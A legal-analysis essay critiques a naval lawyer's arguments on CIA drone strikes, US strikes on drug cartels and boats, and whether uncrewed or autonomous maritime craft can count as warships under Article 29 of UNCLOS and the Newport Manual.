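Critics argued that CIA officers who fly armed drones are unlawful combatants. Pedrozo answers that a civilian who fights does not commit a war crime by doing so, but loses protection from attack and has no immunity from prosecution. He quotes Philip Alston, the UN investigator on unlawful killings, who agreed and added that CIA officers could be charged with murder wherever they carried out a strike. This account of the law is sound but uncomfortable for the government Pedrozo was defending. He notes that the Pentagon avoids the problem by reserving combat for uniformed personnel, but its rules do not govern the CIA.

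The dispute about who may be targeted concerns guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that promotes the Geneva Conventions. Under that guidance, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, but people with a continuous combat role in an armed group lose it for as long as they belong to the group. Pedrozo imagines an Afghan baker who plants a roadside bomb, kills five soldiers and gets home unseen. Once he is home, soldiers may arrest him but not attack him, unless he has a continuous combat role. Pedrozo also objects that the ICRC counts a contractor who loads a missile onto a drone as taking a direct part, but not a person who assembles a roadside bomb. The ICRC's reason is that the missile is for a specific operation, while the bomb may not be. Pedrozo's objection is still fair, since roadside bombs were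 killing more American troops in Afghanistan than any other weapon.

Pedrozo prefers the approach of Israel's Supreme Court, which treats someone who joins a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of attacks as a target even during short rests between them. The court also required forces to arrest a suspect rather than kill him when they could do so without excessive risk, and to hold an independent investigation after each attack on a suspect. Pedrozo praises these safeguards but never reconciles them with his statements earlier in the article that trying to capture terrorists first "borders on the ridiculous" and that the law does not require it.

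Some critics claimed that the strikes killed 50 civilians for every militant and were therefore disproportionate. Pedrozo correctly replies that the law weighs expected civilian harm against expected military advantage and does not compare body counts. He puts civilians at under 30 percent of the dead. The study he cites gives 908 to 1,347 people killed, including 618 to 966 militants, which makes the civilian share 28 to 32 percent.

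### From al-Qaeda to the drug cartels

In February 2025 the State Department designated eight criminal groups as terrorist organisations, including Mexico's Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels. A Pentagon official then testified that US forces had no legal authority for drone strikes on cartels in Mexico. Pedrozo responded on 21 April in the Lieber Institute's *Cross-Border Drone Strikes Against Mexican Drug Cartels* (2025). He agreed that the designation alone did not authorise strikes, but argued that self-defence could.

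He points out that more than 105,000 people died of drug overdoses in the United States in 2023, over 70 percent of them from opioids. He compares the "scale and effect" of trafficking with those of a conventional attack and concludes that trafficking is an armed attack. He adds that Mexico has proved unable or unwilling to stop it, and an American general estimated in 2021 that cartels controlled 30 to 35 percent of the country. He argues that the United States could therefore lawfully strike drug laboratories without Mexico's consent, but concedes that this would damage relations.

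Horton (2024), in *Bomb Thy Neighbor*, had already argued that such strikes would violate international law. CERL, an American centre for ethics and law, reports that Geoffrey Corn, a retired Army judge advocate, told Newsweek that operations in Mexico without Mexico's authorisation would be "an act of aggression". The main weakness in Pedrozo's argument is that selling drugs, however deadly, is not a use of armed force. Scale and effects help to show whether a use of force is serious enough to count as an armed attack, but they do not turn a sale into a use of force. Al-Qaeda set out to kill Americans with bombs and aircraft, whereas a cartel profits from repeat customers.

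American forces then began attacking boats, and on 2 September 2025 they destroyed one in the southern Caribbean, killing eleven people whom the government called members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. RealClearWire's *US Exercises Self Defense to Destroy Narco Terrorist Boats* (2025) defended the attack three weeks later. On 15 December, after about 22 strikes, American Affairs published *The Case for U.S. Self-Defense against Narcoterrorism*, a longer essay with nearly the same opening. The journal lists it under Pedrozo's name, but its use of "we" and "the authors" suggests that he had a co-author.

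In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. Pedrozo's April post applied the court's language of scale and effect to Mexico, but the essay rejects this threshold as an invention of the judges that leaves states helpless against repeated small attacks. It prefers the long-standing American view that any illegal use of force may justify self-defence. The argument is serious, but it still requires a use of force. An analysis at Just Security, which lists Pedrozo among those who have written on the question, finds no basis for military action unless traffickers commit violent acts against the United States. It also concludes that drug trafficking alone cannot create an armed conflict.

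As evidence of violence, the essay describes shootings, murders and apartment building takeovers by Tren de Aragua in American cities, and it presents the gang as an irregular force of Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela. These crimes do not show that the people on a particular boat were attacking anyone. The link to Maduro is also doubtful, since the US National Intelligence Council judged in April 2025 that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. The essay's death toll fits poorly with the first target, a boat from Venezuela, because the essay attributes over 70 percent of overdose deaths to synthetic opioids, largely fentanyl from Mexico.

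Corn and Watkin (2025), in *Attacking Drug Boats*, called the government's claims of self-defence and armed conflict "inherently defective". The strikes also raise the question of whether killing was necessary. In 2011 Pedrozo dismissed capture because al-Qaeda's leaders were hiding in places that soldiers could hardly reach. A boat on the open sea is much easier to reach. The essay answers that the Navy and Coast Guard have mostly failed to stop the traffic by interception, but this does not show that a patrol could not stop a particular boat, and the essay also reports that American forces took two survivors into custody after a strike in October.

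The administration's justification resembles Pedrozo's. According to the Atlantic Council's *Was Trump's strike on an alleged Venezuelan drug boat legal?*, President Trump also claimed self-defence and wrote that some states in the region were unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. The "unable or unwilling" doctrine adds little in international waters, where no host state's territory is involved. *Killing Spree*, a critical report by the advocacy group WOLA, finds that several Latin American governments applauded the strikes and that El Salvador, the Dominican Republic, and Trinidad and Tobago appear to have given logistical help.

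The essay finally replies to its critics that other states must respect the American view of self-defence as "equally valid" because states are sovereign equals. Pedrozo does not treat China's view of the EEZ as equally valid. Equal sovereignty gives every state a part in making customary law, but a state's interpretation of the law can still be wrong.

The criticism continued in 2026. In *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable*, Maurer (2026), a retired judge advocate, discussed how a future administration might decide whom to prosecute for the strikes. In *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful*, Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara (2026) objected to the use of military force for law enforcement. On 1 December, in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard admiral, urged Congress to end the killings through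 the annual defence bill. Pedrozo does not appear to have answered them; on 4 December 2026 his post about Mexico was still the first on his Articles of War page.

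## When a vessel with no one on board counts as a warship

On 15 December 2016 a Chinese warship took one of two underwater gliders that the survey ship USNS Bowditch was recovering about 50 miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese frigate had ordered the Bowditch out of the Yellow Sea in 2001. The glider had no one on board and was collecting data on salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound. The Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune vessel" of the United States and demanded it back, and China returned it about five days later.

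The day after the seizure, Kraska and Pedrozo (2016) argued in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea* that the glider was a vessel with sovereign immunity but not a warship. (They date the seizure to the 16th, the day they published.) Under the manuals that Pedrozo helps write, a craft with no one on board can now be a warship.

### Vessel, immune craft, warship or weapon

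An unmanned maritime system is a surface or underwater craft with no one on board, whether a person steers it remotely or it steers itself. Its rights depend on which of four legal statuses it has, and some craft have more than one.

A vessel, or ship, has navigational rights, including innocent passage through foreign territorial seas, and must follow the rules for preventing collisions. A craft that a state uses only for non-commercial purposes has sovereign immunity, which means that in peacetime no other state may board, search or seize it. Warships have this immunity too, and in an international armed conflict they are the only vessels with belligerent rights, which are the rights to attack the enemy, stop and search merchant ships, capture them and enforce a blockade. A weapon, such as a torpedo or a mine, has no navigational or belligerent rights of its own, but the armed forces that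 launch it exercise theirs by using it.

Article 29 of UNCLOS requires a warship to belong to a state's armed forces and bear external marks of its nationality. It must also be "under the command of an officer duly commissioned by the government", whose name appears on a service list, and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

These conditions come from the campaign against privateering, the practice of licensing private owners to capture enemy ships for profit, which the Paris Declaration abolished in 1856. In 1907 a Hague convention set out what a merchant ship needed to become a warship, so that governments could not revive privateering under another name. Belligerent rights depend on Article 29 because it requires that people who answer to a state control the use of violence at sea.

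Warship status matters less in peacetime. Schmitt and Goddard point out in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) that UNCLOS also lets other authorised and clearly marked government ships seize pirates or pursue offenders.

### The status of the glider

The weakest part of Kraska and Pedrozo's case was the claim that the glider was a vessel. UNCLOS does not define the word, so they relied on treaties with other purposes. They cited a convention on dumping waste at sea as defining a "vessel" as any "waterborne or airborne craft", but the convention gives that definition for the phrase "vessels and aircraft". If it applied to "vessel" alone, an aeroplane would count as a vessel.

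They also cite the international collision regulations, which cover craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". A glider that carries only its own instruments does not easily fit that description, and Schmitt and Goddard concluded that the regulations do not cover underwater craft of this kind. They added that UNCLOS itself seems to be written for ships with people on board, since Article 94 requires a ship to have a qualified master, officers and crew. They thought it too early for a firm answer, however, because states could still settle the point through what they do and say.

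The claim of immunity was much stronger, because it did not depend on the glider being a vessel. International law protects state property in general as well as government ships, and Schmitt and Goddard thought the American position on immunity appeared sound. Germany's naval manual limits immunity to craft controlled by a ship that is itself immune, but the Bowditch glider probably met that test too. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, argued that US government ownership alone meant China had no right to take or keep the glider.

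Kraska and Pedrozo allowed that an officer might be said to command an unmanned underwater vehicle, but they wrote that such vehicles "are not 'manned by a crew'" and "therefore do not qualify" as warships.

### Crews on shore

In April 2022 the US sea services released a new edition of the Commander's Handbook, which the Stockton Center had spent two years updating. The 2017 edition had described unmanned craft as "sovereign immune craft". Under the new edition, the Navy may designate such a craft as a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means". Pedrozo and Cynthia Parmley, a Navy officer then teaching at the college, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) that neither the commander nor the crew has to be on board, and that the Chief of Naval Operations decides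 which craft become warships.

In 2016, Kraska and Pedrozo treated the lack of a crew as decisive. Article 29 had not changed by 2022, but that year's post reads "manned" more broadly, so that sailors at consoles on shore can be the crew. The post does not mention the earlier view. The two positions are harder to reconcile because the 2016 article's sentence about crews covers unmanned underwater vehicles in general, not only the one glider that nobody had designated as a warship.

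The Handbook is a government manual with many contributors, and the post mostly reports its contents, so neither is quite Pedrozo's own argument. Still, he signed the post and did not object to the new reading. The same year, he and Kraska published *Disruptive Technology and the Law of Naval Warfare*, a book about how existing law applies to new military technology.

The Navy has reason to want warship status for its larger unmanned craft, because in wartime a government ship that is not a warship may not attack. *Naval warfare* (2026), which the Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law based on consultations among states, classes state vessels other than warships and naval auxiliaries as civilian objects until they become military objectives. An armed ship in that class would go into combat as a civilian object, which is close to what the ban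 on privateers was meant to prevent.

Sea Hunter, a 40-metre American trimaran, was built to follow submarines for up to three months with no one on board. If the Navy armed it with torpedoes, a person would have to give the order to launch them. Under the Handbook, the ship can be a warship if a commissioned officer on shore commands it while sailors steer it and watch its sensors remotely. Schmitt and Goddard rejected that result on a "plain text reading" of Article 29, and wrote that even command by remote control would "stretch" the idea of command. *From technology to law*, a recent article in the International Review of the Red Cross, accepts that an officer may command from elsewhere but holds that the crew must be physically present.

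These critics would still allow an existing warship to use unmanned craft to watch a blockade line or inspect the hull of a ship it has stopped. In Schmitt and Goddard's account, the warship is the one exercising the right, as it is when it sends a boarding party in a rubber boat. But the warship has to keep real control. A craft working alone for months, hundreds of miles from any other ship, would be hard to describe as part of a destroyer's equipment.

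Nasu and Letts took no side. They agreed that a plain reading excludes uncrewed craft, but found no evidence that the 1907 drafters meant to exclude them, since the question had never come up. They expected the law to stay unsettled until state practice became extensive and "virtually uniform", and practice is still far from that. Australia's naval classification manual puts remote and autonomous systems in the wider class of "naval vessels", which need not be warships.

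They also raised two practical objections. The first is that an unmanned ship may be unable to inspect a freighter's cargo, although visit and search is one of the main belligerent rights. This is a real limit, but submarines are also badly equipped for inspections and still count as warships. The second objection is more serious for Pedrozo, who has spent much of his career defending navigation rights. Some coastal states already demand notice or permission before foreign warships use innocent passage, and more may do so if the United States unilaterally widens the definition of a warship. That would affect crewed warships too.

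In the dispute over exclusive economic zones, Pedrozo argued that whatever the treaty does not prohibit remains lawful. A similar argument could be made for vessels with no one on board, because Article 29 does not contain the words "on board". The argument is weaker here because Article 29 lists conditions that a state must meet to claim a privileged status.

### The San Remo revision and the Newport Manual

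The experts revising the San Remo Manual had the same argument. According to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, the revision began in 2019 and the pandemic disrupted it. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German law professor who took part, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The San Remo and the Newport Manuals* that there was "considerable opposition" at an online meeting to treating certain unmanned systems as warships. He says some experts, unhappy with the slow pace and the limits on changing the rules, left and wrote their own manual.

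*The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), by Kraska, Pedrozo and seven colleagues, recognises every state's right to designate an unmanned system as a warship. Pedrozo also sits in the San Remo group, so he may have influence over its text as well as the Newport Manual.

Heintschel von Heinegg answers the opponents with a historical argument. The Paris Declaration targeted private owners, who often hired criminals as sailors, so in his view the later definitions, including Article 29, concern military discipline rather than manning. Sailors on shore can be under military discipline as well as sailors at sea.

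He is right about the origin of the rule. *From technology to law* overstates the case against him by claiming that Article 29 "explicitly requires the physical presence of a crew", because physical presence is an inference from the word "manned". The inference is a natural one, though, since people ordinarily call a ship manned when there are people on it, which is why the US Navy itself calls these craft unmanned. Under the Handbook, therefore, unmanned systems become warships when a crew mans them. A court could accept that reading because of the rule's purpose, but it would be going beyond the ordinary meaning of the text.

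The Newport Manual presents its rules as existing law. Mantı (2025), in *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, traces the project partly to a disagreement over whether some San Remo rules state existing law. The same doubt applies to the Newport rule on unmanned warships. Many specialists in this small field reject it and few states have endorsed it, so it is better described as a legal position that the United States and some scholars hold.

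Four of the nine original authors edited the 2025 second edition. The introduction to *Updated Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (Letts 2025) names David Letts, Heintschel von Heinegg, Pedrozo and Kraska as the people mainly behind it. Letts is the scholar who declined to take a side in 2020. The manual is a joint work, so its wording is not necessarily what Pedrozo would have written alone.

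The San Remo revision is not finished. The United Kingdom reported in *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949*, a submission to the United Nations dated 26 May 2026, that a new series of drafting meetings had begun in September 2025 and that the next was due in Singapore later in 2026.

### Explosive boats

On 29 October 2022 Ukraine attacked Russian warships near Sevastopol with seven uncrewed boats and several aerial drones. Charles Layne, a Navy commander teaching at the Naval War College, examined the boats in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s “Suicide Drone Boats” and International Law* (2023). The boats were 18 feet long, weighed about a ton and could carry 440 pounds. They seem to have reached the area by satellite navigation and then been steered on the final run by a pilot watching a video feed. They did little damage that day, but in 2024 similar boats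 reportedly sank a corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship.

Layne concluded that the boats were not ships, because under UNCLOS each state decides which ships to register and Ukraine appeared not to have registered these. They were therefore not warships either, but weapons, which were lawful if their operators could aim them at a particular military target. Ukraine would have gained nothing by registering them as ships unless it also made them warships, since it is unlawful for any other ship to attack.

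Parmley and Pedrozo wrote that an unmanned craft must be a warship, or be launched from one, before it takes part in hostilities. This does not quite cover a boat that soldiers launch from a beach, which is neither a warship nor launched from one. Yet armed forces may fire missiles at ships from land, and there is no obvious reason to treat an explosive boat differently. The second edition of the Newport Manual gives a better answer by classifying Russia's and Ukraine's remotely controlled, expendable, explosive-laden boats as weapons.

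*From technology to law* objects that being expendable or full of explosives has nothing to do with Article 29, and that the manual does not explain whether its classification rests on those features. The objection is fair. Registration is a clearer test, although it also lets a government pick whichever status suits it.

If the boats are weapons, they may also have to meet the rule for torpedoes. A 1907 Hague convention prohibits torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. Layne thought the stronger view was that the rule covers explosive boats, because a live one adrift threatens merchant ships in the same way. A navy could comply by steering the boat home, defusing it or blowing it up remotely. Nasu and Letts had suggested that the answer would probably depend on the designer's intention, so that a craft built for a single attack would count as a torpedo but a recoverable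 one would not.

That distinction is already hard to apply. Media reports in 2025 credited Ukraine's Magura boats with shooting down a Russian helicopter and a fighter jet. A boat that fires missiles and may return to base is not expendable in the way the Newport Manual describes, and it works more like a small warship than a torpedo. It could still be a weapon, however. The US Navy once deployed a mine called CAPTOR, which lawyers still treated as a mine even though it waited for a hostile submarine and then launched a torpedo at it.

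### Vessels that make their own decisions

The second edition also covers vessels that act "independently of human decision-making". According to Kraska's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the edition clarifies that an officer may still command such a vessel and that its crew may serve "on board another ship or ashore".

The part about command is defensible. A captain who is asleep still commands the ship, and an officer on shore can set an autonomous vessel's mission and limits and answer for the result. *From technology to law* raises the objection that a fully autonomous craft has no commanding officer because software cannot hold a commission, but under the Newport Manual the officer is a person located elsewhere, not the software.

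The part about the crew is harder to accept. Sailors who steer a ship from shore do much of what a crew on board would do, but when the vessel makes the decisions, it is unclear in what sense they man it. Heintschel von Heinegg's historical argument does not help much. If Article 29 exists to put violence at sea in the hands of disciplined people, the discipline of a crew that decides nothing gives little assurance about what the vessel will do. The crew of a remotely operated warship could lose control in the same way if the radio link broke. For weapons, *From technology to law* proposes a new rule, borrowed from the rules on naval mines, that unmanned craft should disable themselves within an hour of losing contact, but a navy would be reluctant to do that to a large ship.

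In a 2023 chapter on autonomous systems, Pedrozo discussed the collision regulations and human judgment over the use of force. The regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". Whether an unmanned craft's cameras and microphones are enough depends partly on how literally one reads a rule written for sailors. Pedrozo cannot easily avoid the problem, because he and Kraska had insisted in 2016 that the glider was a vessel under these regulations, which would mean the rules bind the glider as well as the ships around it. Member states of the International Maritime Organization have been working on a separate code for autonomous surface ships.

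Parmley and Pedrozo cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09 (misnumbered 3900.09 in their post). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept that phrase when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it is American policy, which a later administration can change. According to the Handbook, the law of war does not prohibit autonomy in a weapon that meets the general rules for all weapons.

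Those rules apply whatever the vessel's status. Layne asks whether a swarm of autonomous boats could recognise a hospital ship in a confused battle, or break off an attack when a civilian ferry came near. Schmitt and Goddard give the example of a craft that cannot distinguish warships from civilian vessels but is sent to attack in a port that both use. The attack would be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, even if the craft were a properly designated warship.
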